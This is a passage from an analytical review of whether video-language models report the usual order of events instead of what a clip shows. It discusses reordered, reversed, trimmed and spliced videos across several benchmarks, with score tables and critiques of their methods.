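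The three collections of kitchen videos are very predictable. In GTEA, "put" follows "close" about 95.5% of the time. In Breakfast, frying a pancake follows pouring the batter into the pan about 91% of the time. The prior odds of "put" after "close" in GTEA are therefore about 21 to 1, so a system that has just seen "close" would need evidence stronger than that before it should expect any other action.

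Kim and colleagues masked the second action in such pairs and relabelled it as "no action". Models trained on the ordinary videos still tended to label the masked stretch with an action. They also shuffled the action segments and trained new models on the shuffled videos. Tested on shuffled videos, these models were 1.5 to 18.7 percentage points less accurate than models trained and tested on the ordinary versions, across all 13 combinations of model and collection. Part of the accuracy on ordinary videos therefore seems to come from the predictable order of the actions. Models can reasonably use that order when it holds, but their accuracy on ordinary footage then overstates how well they recognize each action by sight.

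### Strange events in unedited footage

Researchers can also look for footage of people doing things in odd ways. *VERHallu* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 574 clips from the *Mr. Bean* television series and films, whose main character solves everyday problems absurdly. Most clips last one to two minutes. Annotators wrote questions about why something happened, what happened next and which smaller event was part of a larger one.

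The questions about order take the form "What happens after this event?" and have seven options. Two wrong options are plausible given the scene and the question, two more are plausible given the question alone, and another two let the model decline to answer. People got 92.4% of these questions right, Gemini 3 Pro 55.0% and GPT-4o 36.0%. Random guessing would score 14.3%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o answered a random sample of up to 200 questions of each type. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.5%, but the larger 72B version scored 28.7%.

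These scores show that the models misread the clips, but they are weaker evidence that expectation was the cause. Every wrong option that names an event was written to be tempting, so a model that picked an event at random would also appear biased. VERHallu has no matching set of ordinary clips, so it cannot measure how much of the difficulty comes from the strangeness of the events. Dense slapstick may be hard to follow in sampled frames even when nothing unexpected happens. Zhang and colleagues did find that models chose the wrong answers suggested by the scene more often than those suggested by the question alone, so the models were evidently using the pictures to some extent but filling in a plausible continuation.

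*Reasoning is All You Need for Video Generalization* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2025) changes the question instead of the video. It introduces COVER, a benchmark of about 2,900 question pairs. In one example, a boy blows air through a balloon and then releases it. The first question is whether he does this, and the second is whether he would still do it in that order if the actions in the video were reversed. Accuracy fell from 70.3% on ordinary questions to 45.9% on hypothetical ones for GPT-4o, from 74.8% to 49.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 76.7% to 59.5% for the open model InternVL2.5-78B.

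At most, these drops on COVER suggest that the models have difficulty rearranging events in a hypothetical case. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step raised its hypothetical score from 51.5% to 58.6%, which fits that explanation. The drops are not evidence of expectation bias, because the clip shows the usual order and the model has to imagine another, so a model that answers from the clip gets the question wrong. The totals also cover 13 kinds of task, including colour, counting and emotion, and most of these don't involve the order of steps.

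### Could the cuts be to blame?

Reordered clips contain abrupt cuts, for example from a finished dish to raw ingredients. Perhaps these cuts confuse the models, rather than the unusual order. Films also use such cuts for flashbacks, so a model that reports the usual order may reasonably be describing when the events took place instead of when the clip showed them. The prompts for the campfire video and for REVEAL's ordering questions both asked for the order shown in the video, which makes the flashback reading less natural but doesn't rule it out.

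Three results suggest that cuts alone don't cause the errors. GPT-4o did well on VECTOR's unrelated clips with four events, although the cuts there are at least as abrupt. REVEAL's annotators scored 94.9% on the reordered cooking videos without knowing that the videos had been altered. And if the cuts merely confused the models, their mistakes should be spread evenly over the wrong options, but the models chose the expected answer far more often than an even spread would produce.

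Kim and colleagues' shuffled training provides further evidence, although from a different kind of model. The models were trained on thousands of such cuts, so the cuts were no longer unfamiliar, but accuracy was still lower than on ordinary videos.

Models also make mistakes about the order of events in unedited video. REVEAL's probe on false claims includes some that swap two events from such a video. People rejected 96% of these claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81% and Qwen3-VL-235B only 41%. However, the pressure to give a wrong answer comes from the user in this probe, and a model that agrees with almost anything would also score badly because every claim is false.

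None of this rules out a mixed explanation, in which the cuts make the sequence harder to follow and the model then relies on its event prior. Most errors would still be the expected answer, but the clip's evidence for the actual order would be weaker for the model than it looks to a person. This matters in practice because a surveillance recording of someone doing things in an odd order has no such cuts.

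A fairer comparison would keep the cuts and change only the order. A researcher could cut a recipe video into steps and rejoin them in the original order, or swap two steps that have no usual order, such as chopping carrots and chopping onions. If the errors appeared only when the swap broke the usual order, the cuts could not be the cause. REVEAL provides no score for its cooking videos in their original order, so its results can't rule out the cuts. Cao and colleagues already have suitable pairs of videos, in which two events fill two fixed slots and the second video uses the same event frames with the events swapped. They built these pairs to study how models respond to users' claims, but the same design could test expectation if the events had a strong usual order.

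### What newer models can do

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 69% on reordered cooking videos and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 3% on shuffled ones can't be compared to measure progress, because the newer model only had to choose among four options while the older one had to produce a complete order.

*EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of progress. It tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 579 sets of questions, which use four or six frames from real recordings of people handling objects. The questions ask which of two actions came first, such as switching on a lamp or opening a notebook, and models can also answer "unclear". When the frames made the order clear, GPT-6.1 Sol was right 97.7% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon 96.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 92.0%. The best open models were close behind. Qwen3.8-27B scored 95.0% when it reasoned before answering, but 77.0%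 when it didn't.

However, the questions do not put the frames in conflict with a usual order. Feng and colleagues checked this by giving 15 open model configurations descriptions of the two actions, without any frames, and asking which order was correct. The models picked the true order between 48.6% and 52.4% of the time, which is about chance. The main prompt also told every model not to infer the order from typical routines, an instruction missing from the published campfire prompt.

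When the frames showed only one of the two actions, the correct answer was "unclear", but most of the open models still named an order. They tended to guess that the visible action came first, although it did so only about half the time. So even when two actions have no usual order, a model may assume one by default.

These results make poor perception a less likely explanation for any errors by the newest models, at least when the clip shows two clearly visible actions. Neither VECTOR nor REVEAL includes GPT-6.1 Sol or the two newest Gemini models, and the EvOrderBench scores don't show whether those models would correctly report the order of steps in a recipe video that starts with the serving.

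## What do models report when a clip is played backwards?

Reversing a clip changes the order of events without adding cuts, so it avoids one of the main doubts about reordered clips. But unlike reordering the steps of a recipe, it also reverses every movement within a step, so a knife rises out of a carrot and the two halves join up.

Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, state formally that a clip and its reversal contain exactly the same frames if we ignore their order. Reversing a clip also reverses the answers to many questions about change, so speeding up becomes slowing down and left becomes right. A few answers stay the same. For example, a car moving at constant speed still does so when the clip runs backwards.

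Some clips still show an ordinary event when reversed, such as someone closing a drawer instead of opening it. Both actions are common, so the event prior barely favours either answer, and a mistake mostly suggests that the model didn't follow the movement. In other pairs, one action is more common than its opposite. Xue and colleagues give an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B described a clip as unwrapping whether it was played forwards or backwards, possibly because "unwrapping" is the more common description.

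In a reversed clip, a burning candle grows taller, which is impossible. The event prior strongly favours the wrong account, so the clip tests whether clear evidence can overcome it. A model has to override this prior to report what happens to the candle, but has to use it to tell whether the clip is reversed, because a growing candle suggests reversal only when combined with the expectation that candles shrink as they burn. A model with no event prior could therefore describe the candle's growth perfectly but would do no better than chance at telling whether the clip is reversed.

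Some clips, such as one of a child on a swing, look much the same forwards and backwards. Missing the reversal in such a clip is not evidence of expectation bias or poor visual perception.

### Seven open models and 95 reversed clips

Rahman showed seven open models the 95 reversed clips in TempCompass, which have their own correct answers. The models received the clips as ordinary videos, so they could detect the reversal only from the frames. Each model answered 297 questions about the reversed clips and the matching questions about the originals (294 for Molmo2-8B). About half the questions were about a change in some attribute, and the rest were about the direction of movement.

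In the table, the *forward answer* is the one that was right for the original clip. PerceptionLM is another family of open models.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on reversed clips | Errors that give the forward answer | Share expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 79% | 56% | 73% | 37% |
| Molmo2-8B | 79% | 57% | 73% | 37% |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 78% | 56% | 68% | 37% |
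| Qwen3-VL-4B | 80% | 47% | 75% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79% | 56% | 75% | 37% |
| PerceptionLM-3B | 73% | 55% | 59% | 38% |
| PerceptionLM-1B | 67% | 46% | 31% | 38% |

Every model scored 19 to 33 points lower when the clips were played backwards. For six of the seven models, 59% to 75% of the errors were the answer that was correct for the forward clip, compared with about 37% if the models had picked wrong options at random. In one reversed time-lapse of a construction site, the building comes down, but models said it was "being constructed".

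The drop in accuracy is weak evidence of expectation bias, because anything that makes reversed clips harder would lower the score. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for PerceptionLM-1B (22 points) and Qwen3-VL-8B (23 points), but their errors differed. Three quarters of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors were the forward answer, while PerceptionLM-1B chose that answer slightly less often than it would have if its errors were random.

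PerceptionLM-1B answered 88% of the attribute questions correctly on the original clips, so it wasn't simply unable to do the task. On the reversed clips it got half of them wrong, and 40% of those mistakes were forward answers, almost exactly the 39% expected by chance. Rahman notes that the model may lack the event prior, or may understand too little of a reversed clip for the prior to show.

Qwen3-VL-8B got 44% of the questions about reversed clips wrong, and it gave the forward answer to 33% of all the questions about these clips. Random errors at the same rate would have produced the forward answer to 16% of the questions, so chance does not explain about 17 forward answers per 100 questions.

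### Can models tell which way a clip is running?

AoTBench, which Xue and colleagues published in 2025, has three tasks. The first joins a clip and its reversal into one video, with two seconds of black between them, and tests whether a model can identify which part runs backwards. This task has 144 questions from ReverseFilm and 500 from UCF101, a collection of videos of human actions.

The second task uses 1,992 videos with human-written captions for both forward and reversed playback, such as a person fitting a light bulb and a person removing one. In one version, the model sees a single clip and chooses between the two captions. In the other, it sees the forward and reversed clips joined together and chooses the one that fits a caption.

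The third task consists of 1,800 questions from existing benchmarks, chosen for their high divergence scores. Xue and colleagues first removed any question that all three of their evaluator models had answered correctly. Two of those evaluators, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, appear in the table below, so the selection biases the last column against them.

| Model | Direction, ReverseFilm | Direction, UCF101 | Choose the clip | Choose the caption | Order-sensitive questions |
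|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 69.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.4% | 52.8% | 60.4% | 58.9% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0% | 51.6% | 53.4% | 66.6% | 49.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 50.0% | 51.6% | 56.3% | 62.4% | 46.2% |

Seven of the eight open models that Xue and colleagues tested without extra training scored exactly 50.0% and 51.6% on the direction task, because they gave the same answer whatever the video showed. It isn't clear that expectation bias caused this. One of the two parts must run backwards, so a belief that events run forwards doesn't favour either option. The models may just have preferred one option.

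Three of the four models in the table did clearly better at choosing a caption for one clip than at choosing a clip for a caption, so the joined videos may be part of the difficulty.

### How people compare

In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) avoid joined videos by showing models one clip at a time and asking whether it runs forwards or backwards. The clips come from a 2023 experiment by Nao Hanyu and colleagues, in which ten people judged 360 three-second clips of everyday scenes in both directions. The participants misjudged 39% of the reversed clips but only 9% of the forward ones, so they too leaned towards "forward".

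People did worst on back-and-forth movements, where they were right 61% of the time, compared with 81% to 85% for falling objects, explosions and other kinds of motion. Matta and colleagues dropped the back-and-forth clips and kept 212 on which people largely agreed. Human accuracy on these is 89.2%, which shows that the clips are clear but overstates how well people judge everyday footage. The error rates on all 360 clips imply an accuracy of about 76%.

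The next table splits each accuracy into its two halves. We can calculate these from the overall accuracy and the F1 scores that Matta and colleagues report for each direction. (An F1 score combines how many clips of one kind a model finds with how often it is right when it names that kind.)

| | Accuracy | Forward clips judged "forward" | Reversed clips judged "backward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.2% | 98% | 80% |
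| GPT-4.1 | 60.1% | 66% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.9% | 77% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 56.1% | 96% | 16% |
| o3 | 55.2% | 92% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 89% | 16% |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 52.1% | 22% | 83% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5 labeled about one in six reversed clips "backward", but only 4% of forward clips. Its "backward" label is therefore roughly 4-to-1 evidence that a clip is reversed. GPT-4.1 has higher accuracy, but it labels so many forward clips "backward" that the label is only about 1.6-to-1 evidence. In a collection where one clip in twenty is reversed, a clip that either model labels "backward" would still more likely be running forward.

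A model that answers "forward" by default may be showing a bias towards the word more than an expectation about the scene. Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an open Nvidia model, leaned heavily towards "backward", which Matta and colleagues attribute to the many reversed clips in its training. Forward-or-backward answers are therefore weaker evidence of expectation bias than the answers in Rahman's test, where models had to report what was happening.

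One reversed clip of two men arm-wrestling opens with one man's arm almost flat on the table, and the arm then rises. Qwen2.5-VL-72B identified the contest, described how such a match normally goes, and answered that the clip fitted that pattern and ran forwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same pattern but also reported the rising arm, and answered correctly. If these explanations reflect how the models reached their answers, both models could predict the usual course of a match, but only Gemini detected that the clip contradicted it.

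A shortage of frames doesn't explain the scores. GPT-4.1 reached 57.3% at two frames per second and 60.6% when it received all 30. More reasoning didn't help either. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.1% at its lowest setting and 58.7% at its highest. With 424 videos, a difference that small could be chance.

The clips contain enough information for a machine to judge playback direction, so people's advantage over the general-purpose models doesn't depend on anything that only people can see. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a video-language model designed to preserve information about order and trained it to judge playback direction. It scored 98.1% on the same test, above the human figure.

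### Opposite actions in matched pairs

Newer proprietary models appear in DyBench, the test from Du and colleagues. It has 1,507 pairs of videos, and its main score is pair accuracy (both videos right). Only one of its three tasks relies purely on reversal:

- Reversible Dynamics plays an action in both directions, such as zipping and unzipping a jacket or a flower opening and closing. The options are the two opposite actions and an unrelated one.
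- Moving Direction asks which way something moves. The second video is a mirror image of the first, and some are also reversed.
- Event Sequence joins the same two segments in opposite orders and asks about their order.

| Pair accuracy | Reversible Dynamics | Moving Direction | Event Sequence | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 36.8% | 84.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.0% | 9.6% | 57.0% | 44.9% |
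| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.8% | 18.2% | 59.7% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.3% | 18.0% | 51.1% | 45.4% |
| Random guessing | 11.1% | 6.3% | 25.0% | 13.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got both directions right for more than nine in ten reversible actions. It relied on the order of the frames, since shuffling them cut its pair accuracy over the whole benchmark to 7.7%. Its accuracy on reversible actions is much higher than any result in AoTBench, but the models are newer and most of the reversed clips show ordinary events. The model can evidently tell opening from closing, but its score is much weaker evidence about what it would report for an event that doesn't normally happen, such as a candle rebuilding itself.

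The models did worst on Moving Direction, where knowing what usually happens helps least. Objects don't generally move left more often than right, so GPT-5.1's 9.6% probably reflects poor perception of movement. Luan and colleagues found a similar weakness in three recent open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B. These models scored between 16% and 32% on questions about speed and frequency from the TOMATO benchmark, where guessing gives 24%. When shown a toy car speeding up, all three said its speed was constant, which would be wrong whether the clip was played forwards or backwards.

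DyBench also shows why a lower score on altered videos is hard to interpret. Across all three tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 88.3% of questions about the original videos correctly and 82.2% of all questions, which implies about 76% on the altered ones. Most of that 12-point gap must come from the other two tasks, because Gemini was right about 96% of single clips in Reversible Dynamics. A mirror image doesn't contradict any usual order of events, so at least part of the gap probably isn't caused by the model expecting what usually happens.

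Pair accuracy doesn't show a bias here either. GPT-5.1 was right about 80.7% of single clips in Reversible Dynamics. If its mistakes were independent, its pair accuracy would be 65%, which is almost exactly its actual score. Finding a bias would require knowing how often the model named the forward action when it was wrong.

Chakraborty and colleagues instead use reversed frames as a wrong answer. Their models watch an ordinary video and choose the set of frames that comes before or after a given action. The four options are the correct frames, the same frames backwards, a scrambled sample and frames from the wrong side of the action. They tested ten models, including GLM-5V-Turbo and Kimi-K2.6, and more than half scored below chance. Expecting events to run forwards should help a model reject the reversed option. The overall scores don't show how many of the errors were reversed frames,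 but they give little sign that the models used this expectation.

DyBench, AoTBench and the test from Matta and colleagues do not include GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon, the two models that did very well at ordering clearly visible actions.

### Are reversed clips simply harder?

Models might misread reversed clips only because training footage rarely shows movements such as people walking backwards up to a door or water flowing into a tap. Rahman agrees that reversed clips are harder, but points out that six of the seven models favoured the forward answer instead of choosing wrong options at random.

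This reply works against total confusion but not partial confusion. Suppose a reversed clip shows a background turning from blue to pink, and a model sees both colours but can't tell which came first. It can rule out any option that mentions green, so it guesses between the two directions, and all its mistakes are the forward answer. Qwen3-VL-8B's results on attribute questions look much like this. It was right about 67% of the reversed clips, and 94% of its errors were the forward answer. A model would produce nearly the same figures if it followed the order in one third of the reversed clips and guessed between the two directions in the rest. It wouldn't need to prefer the forward answer. It would only have to find reversed clips harder than the originals, on which Qwen3-VL-8B scored 97%.

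A model that gives the forward answer more often than the correct one would be stronger evidence, because guessing between two options can't produce that. Qwen3-VL-4B did this on questions about direction of movement, giving the correct answer to 33% of them and the forward answer to 45%. But there were only 153 such questions, so the gap could be partly chance. None of the other six models showed this pattern on either type of question.

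Another check is to reverse clips that have no strong usual direction. When Rahman played TVBench's scene changes backwards, the accuracy of the four Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL models tested fell from 85–89% to about 78%. On questions about which everyday action came first, the same models fell much further, from just over 80% to 55–64%, where guessing gives 50%. So backwards playback alone lowers these models' accuracy fairly little, but reversing people's actions lowers it more. This fits expectation bias, but it also fits the objection, because training footage lacks people moving backwards, while a reversed scene change looks like any other scene change.

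Matta and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on up to 5,000 examples, half of them reversed, from the same source as their test. The models answered "forward" less often after training, but their accuracy stayed at about 50%. Training changed how often they gave each answer without teaching them to distinguish the two directions, which suggests that unfamiliarity with reversed clips is not the whole problem. The 98.1% from Han and colleagues shows that training can succeed in a model designed for the task.

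Impossible events can also be shown without reversing a clip. *When Perception Collides with Priors* (2026) uses generated videos, including one in which a tiny hand emerges from a flying foam dart. Some models consistently answered from what the videos showed, while others always relied on common sense. Backwards playback can't explain the second group's answers, but generated videos of impossible events are also unlike most training footage.

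A cleaner test would reverse clips in which the original event is the less usual of two opposites. Suppose a model's default answer for clips of people handling presents is "unwrapping". A clip of someone wrapping a present looks like unwrapping when reversed, so the default answer becomes correct. Accuracy should therefore rise if the model relies on that default, but fall if reversed clips are simply harder.

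## Do models report expected events that were cut out, and miss unexpected ones that were put in?

A researcher makes a *gapped clip* by removing one event from a video and joining the remaining footage. The footage still runs forwards and in order, so it has none of the unfamiliar movements that complicate reversed clips. A model that fills the gap from its event prior will report an event that no frame shows.

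Filling a gap is sometimes correct. If a clip shows a raw egg and then an omelette, someone must have cracked the egg, and a good answer to "What happened?" could include that. The same answer would be wrong if the question were "What does the video show?" An incident reviewer needs to separate what the video shows from what they infer, because a recording that stops just before a punch lands doesn't show that it landed.

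### Removing a step from the middle

For REVEAL, Sethuraman and colleagues took 100 clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings, and cut parts out of them. In one task, the model must pick the correct sequence of actions from four options. In the other, it must write one sentence about what is visible. The prompt for the second task includes an instruction not to guess at missing steps and a note that the video may look incomplete.

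| | Picks the right sequence | Writes a faithful summary |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 38% |
| GPT-5-nano | 64% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32% | 18% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 30% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28% | 15% |

Strict grading accounts for part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 32-point drop between the tasks, which Sethuraman and colleagues take as a sign that models have trouble leaving out the expected event when they write freely. GPT-4o-mini judged each sentence and was instructed to be "maximally strict" and to fail any sentence that added an action or inferred a cause, intention, outcome or transition. If the removed step was rinsing a knife, a sentence saying that someone picks up the knife "to cut vegetables" would fail for stating a purpose, even though it doesn't mention rinsing. So the 62% of Gemini's summaries that failed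 is closer to an upper limit on how often it reported the removed event than to an estimate.

People's summaries failed 22% of the time, and Sethuraman and colleagues say that annotators occasionally described expected actions they hadn't seen. Strict grading could explain the 40-point gap between people and Gemini only if models add far more detail to a sentence than people do, which is possible. REVEAL has no comparison with summaries of the uncut videos graded in the same way, which would show how many failures have nothing to do with the cuts.

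The three lowest scores for picking the sequence are close to the 25% that guessing would give. The models with those scores probably extracted little information from the clips, so their poor summaries are weak evidence about whether models report what usually happens instead of what the clip shows.

### Removing the ending

*MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts off the end of the action instead. The researchers chose 11 sports in which the outcome is almost certain once the athlete has started, including diving, long jump and javelin. They used existing annotations of where each phase begins to delete everything from the landing, the water entry or the release onwards. They then showed ten open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 32 frames from each full and cut clip. The models said whether the video shows the ending and, in a separate task, described the sequence of actions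 in the cut clip.

| Model | Says the full clip shows the ending | Says the cut clip shows the ending | Describes the missing ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 66.8% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 54.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 99.9% | 99.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.7% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 99.7% | 86.7% | 52.4% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 99.5% | 85.7% | 36.0% |
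| PerceptionLM-8B | 98.9% | 79.6% | 53.7% |
| Molmo2-8B | 96.0% | 74.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.6% | 72.0% | 56.8% |
| Tarsier2-7B | 98.4% | 52.3% | 5.7% |

A habit of saying "yes" could produce the figures for cut clips, so Chen and colleagues also asked whether the video shows *no one* landing. MiniCPM-V-4.5 said "yes" to this for 97% of the cut clips and 86% of the full ones. It agreed with both versions of the question, so its answers are almost no evidence about the landing. Qwen2-VL-7B did much the same. But with either wording, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B usually answered that the cut clip showed the landing, which a habit of agreeing can't explain.

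No model did well when it had to answer both questions correctly for both versions of a clip. Tarsier2-7B got all four answers right for 9.3% of the pairs, compared with 6.3% expected from random guessing.

The descriptions are better evidence than the answers to direct questions because the prompt doesn't mention the missing ending. Nine of the ten models described that ending in 36% to 67% of cases. The grading is also more precise than REVEAL's. Any description that names the ending counts as an error, and a DeepSeek language model judges the rest, with doubtful cases counted in favour of the model being tested. A phrase such as "prepares for landing" could be wrongly counted as an error, though the researchers also reviewed the results by hand. Tarsier2-7B mentioned the missing ending in only 6% of its descriptions but confirmed it about half the time when asked directly, so naming the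 expected event in a question may prompt the error.

A clip that stops just before a jumper lands may show them a few centimetres above the sand, which a viewer could reasonably call a landing. Chen and colleagues largely removed this ambiguity with a further experiment on diving, in which they cut each dive off at different points and asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether the video showed the diver entering the water.

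| Share of the dive shown | Says that the diver enters the water |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 40% | 97% |
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 60% or more | 100% |

At the 30% mark, the diver is still in the take-off phase. None of these clips shows the diver entering the water, so the longer ones only add evidence that an entry will follow. The model answered "no" four times out of five at the 10% mark, so it does not always answer "yes". It may have treated the question as asking whether the video was of a dive, but that wouldn't explain why Qwen3-VL-8B also included missing endings in more than half of its descriptions.

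Everyday actions show a similar pattern. In Charades, a collection of home videos, opening a refrigerator is directly followed by closing it 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues cut such expected actions out of the videos and sorted the clips into four groups by how often the missing action accompanies the remaining one. Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly confirmed the missing action in 53% of clips in the group with the weakest link, 66% and 63% in the next two groups, and 71% in the group with the strongest link. The groups are small (the percentages are consistent with 87 clips each), but the difference between the weakest and strongest groups is larger than chance would usually produce.

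This is good evidence of expectation bias in Qwen3-VL-8B, because its errors become more common as the missing event becomes more predictable.

### Inserting a clip from another video

An event prior could also lead a model to leave out an event that doesn't fit. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *NOAH*, test for this by inserting a clip from one video into another. They use *narrative prior* to mean a model's preference for a coherent story over what the frames show. For each of 1,000 videos, they chose the most similar, a moderately similar and the least similar clip, and made separate versions with each clip at the start, middle and end. This produced 9,000 composite videos, averaging a little over three minutes. Each inserted clip is between an eighth and half as long as the video it was added to, so that frame sampling doesn't miss it.

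The models described each composite video, and a language model compared the events in the description with human annotations refined by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models also answered paired yes-or-no questions about whether the inserted event was present, when it happened relative to the events around it, and whether a made-up but plausible event had happened. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, so guessing gives 25%.

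| Model | Described events that are invented | Original events left out | Inserted events left out | Right about presence | Right about order | Right about made-up events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% | 15.3% | 19.1% | 68.6% | 59.7% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 13.6% | 26.3% | 40.1% | 70.3% | 14.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.7% | 39.3% | 34.4% | 93.7% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.3% | 37.3% | 35.1% | 97.0% | 60.0% | 53.6% |
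| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 27.8% | 48.3% | 43.8% | 68.5% | 48.6% | 38.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 51.4% | 71.1% | 82.5% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 28.1% |

If models suppress events that don't fit, they should leave out inserted events more often than original ones. GPT-4o did so by 14 points. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B also did, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash by a smaller margin. Both Qwen models and LLaVA-OneVision-7B left out original events slightly more often. The comparison is rough because the inserted clip may be longer or more striking than a typical original event.

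A model can leave an event out of its description without having missed it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B left 35% of inserted events out of its descriptions but answered 97% of the paired questions about their presence correctly. What a model mentions also depends on its instructions. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes an experiment that tested four models on still medical images of the chest, each with an added object such as a translucent disc. Two OpenAI models never mentioned the disc when told to count pairs of ribs. When asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected, each of the four models reported the disc in at least 67% of cases.

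### One frame against eight

NOAH's main results can't show how many errors the insertion caused, because models also invent and omit events in ordinary videos. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with three older open models. Each model received eight frames from the original video, and a composite of those eight frames plus one from the inserted clip. Each also received the inserted clip alone, with eight frames instead of one.

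| Model | Inserted event left out, clip alone | Inserted event left out, composite | Right about presence, clip alone | Right about presence, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 80.8% | 90.7% | 67.8% | 58.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 68.4% | 83.0% | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 56.0% | 58.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models disregard the inserted clip to keep the story coherent. But the models received eight frames of the event when it was shown alone and only one in the composite. A single frame may not be enough to tell whether someone is picking a cup up or putting it down, even with no other story around it. The description of the composite also had to cover several other events, leaving less room for this one. These two differences could explain some or all of the increase in omissions. To isolate the effect of the surrounding story, the researchers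 would need to show the same single frame on its own or keep all eight frames in the composite.

The comparison is fairer for invented events because the eight original frames stay the same. Adding the foreign frame raised the share of invented events by 1.6 to 4 percentage points. The models already invented 25% to 48% of the events they described in the unaltered videos, so the insertion accounts for only a small part of the problem. The increase could also come from models misreading the extra frame rather than trying to connect the scenes.

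When Lee and colleagues raised the number of frames from 8 to 64, the share of inserted events that mPLUG-Owl3 left out fell from 57% to 34%. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's share stayed at about 75%, which could reflect a general difficulty with long inputs as easily as a preference for coherence.

LLaVA-OneVision ignored inserted clips more often when they closely resembled the rest of the video. This is also some evidence against the idea that models suppress whatever doesn't fit, because an unrelated clip should break the story more than a similar one does. This model was probably merging similar events instead of rejecting strange ones. For Video-LLaVA, position mattered more, and the model tended to leave out clips placed at the start or in the middle.

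### Noticing the insertion but misplacing it

A model can also detect an unexpected clip but attribute what it shows to the wrong person. Chew, Honcharenko and colleagues (2026), in *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models*, inserted advertisements into longer videos. In one example, a McDonald's advertisement interrupts a documentary with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and a model reports that Tyson is having McDonald's. A control question about a food that appears nowhere in the video, such as ramen, measures how often the model would answer "yes" even when the food isn't shown.

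On average, the 11 open models wrongly answered "yes" 26% of the time for the advertised item and 12% for the control. In 150 real YouTube videos with sponsored segments, the rates were 30% and 12%, so artificial editing isn't the cause. With inserted advertisements, Molmo2-4B's rates were 52% and 21%, while Qwen3-VL-8B's were both under 4%. Qwen3-VL-8B also tended to say "no", denying 20% of true statements about the same videos. An agent based on GPT-5.5 made the error in 5% of cases, against 2% for the control, and people never made it in the sample of questions they answered.

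A shortage of frames can't fully explain these errors. For models that accept only 8 to 32 frames, Chew and colleagues took at least a quarter of them from the advertisement, and giving Qwen3.5-9B up to 256 frames did not reduce its errors.

These errors are almost the opposite of missing the unexpected, because the model must have detected the advertisement to make them. They are also poor evidence that models rely on what usually happens, since nothing about a documentary on black holes makes a hamburger likely. The models may treat everything in one video as connected, or they may detect which things appeared without tracking who did what.

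### Does failing to mention a cut show expectation bias?

REVEAL also tests whether models notice alterations to a video. Sethuraman and colleagues added spatial anomalies to Charades videos, such as a superimposed bus, a colour tint or visual noise. For temporal anomalies, they reversed the video, shuffled 5 seconds of frames, cut out 8 to 10 seconds or mixed in scenes from another video. Each model described the video, said whether it contained anomalies, and then answered a more specific question.

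| | Spatial anomalies detected | Temporal anomalies detected |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3% | 2.9% |

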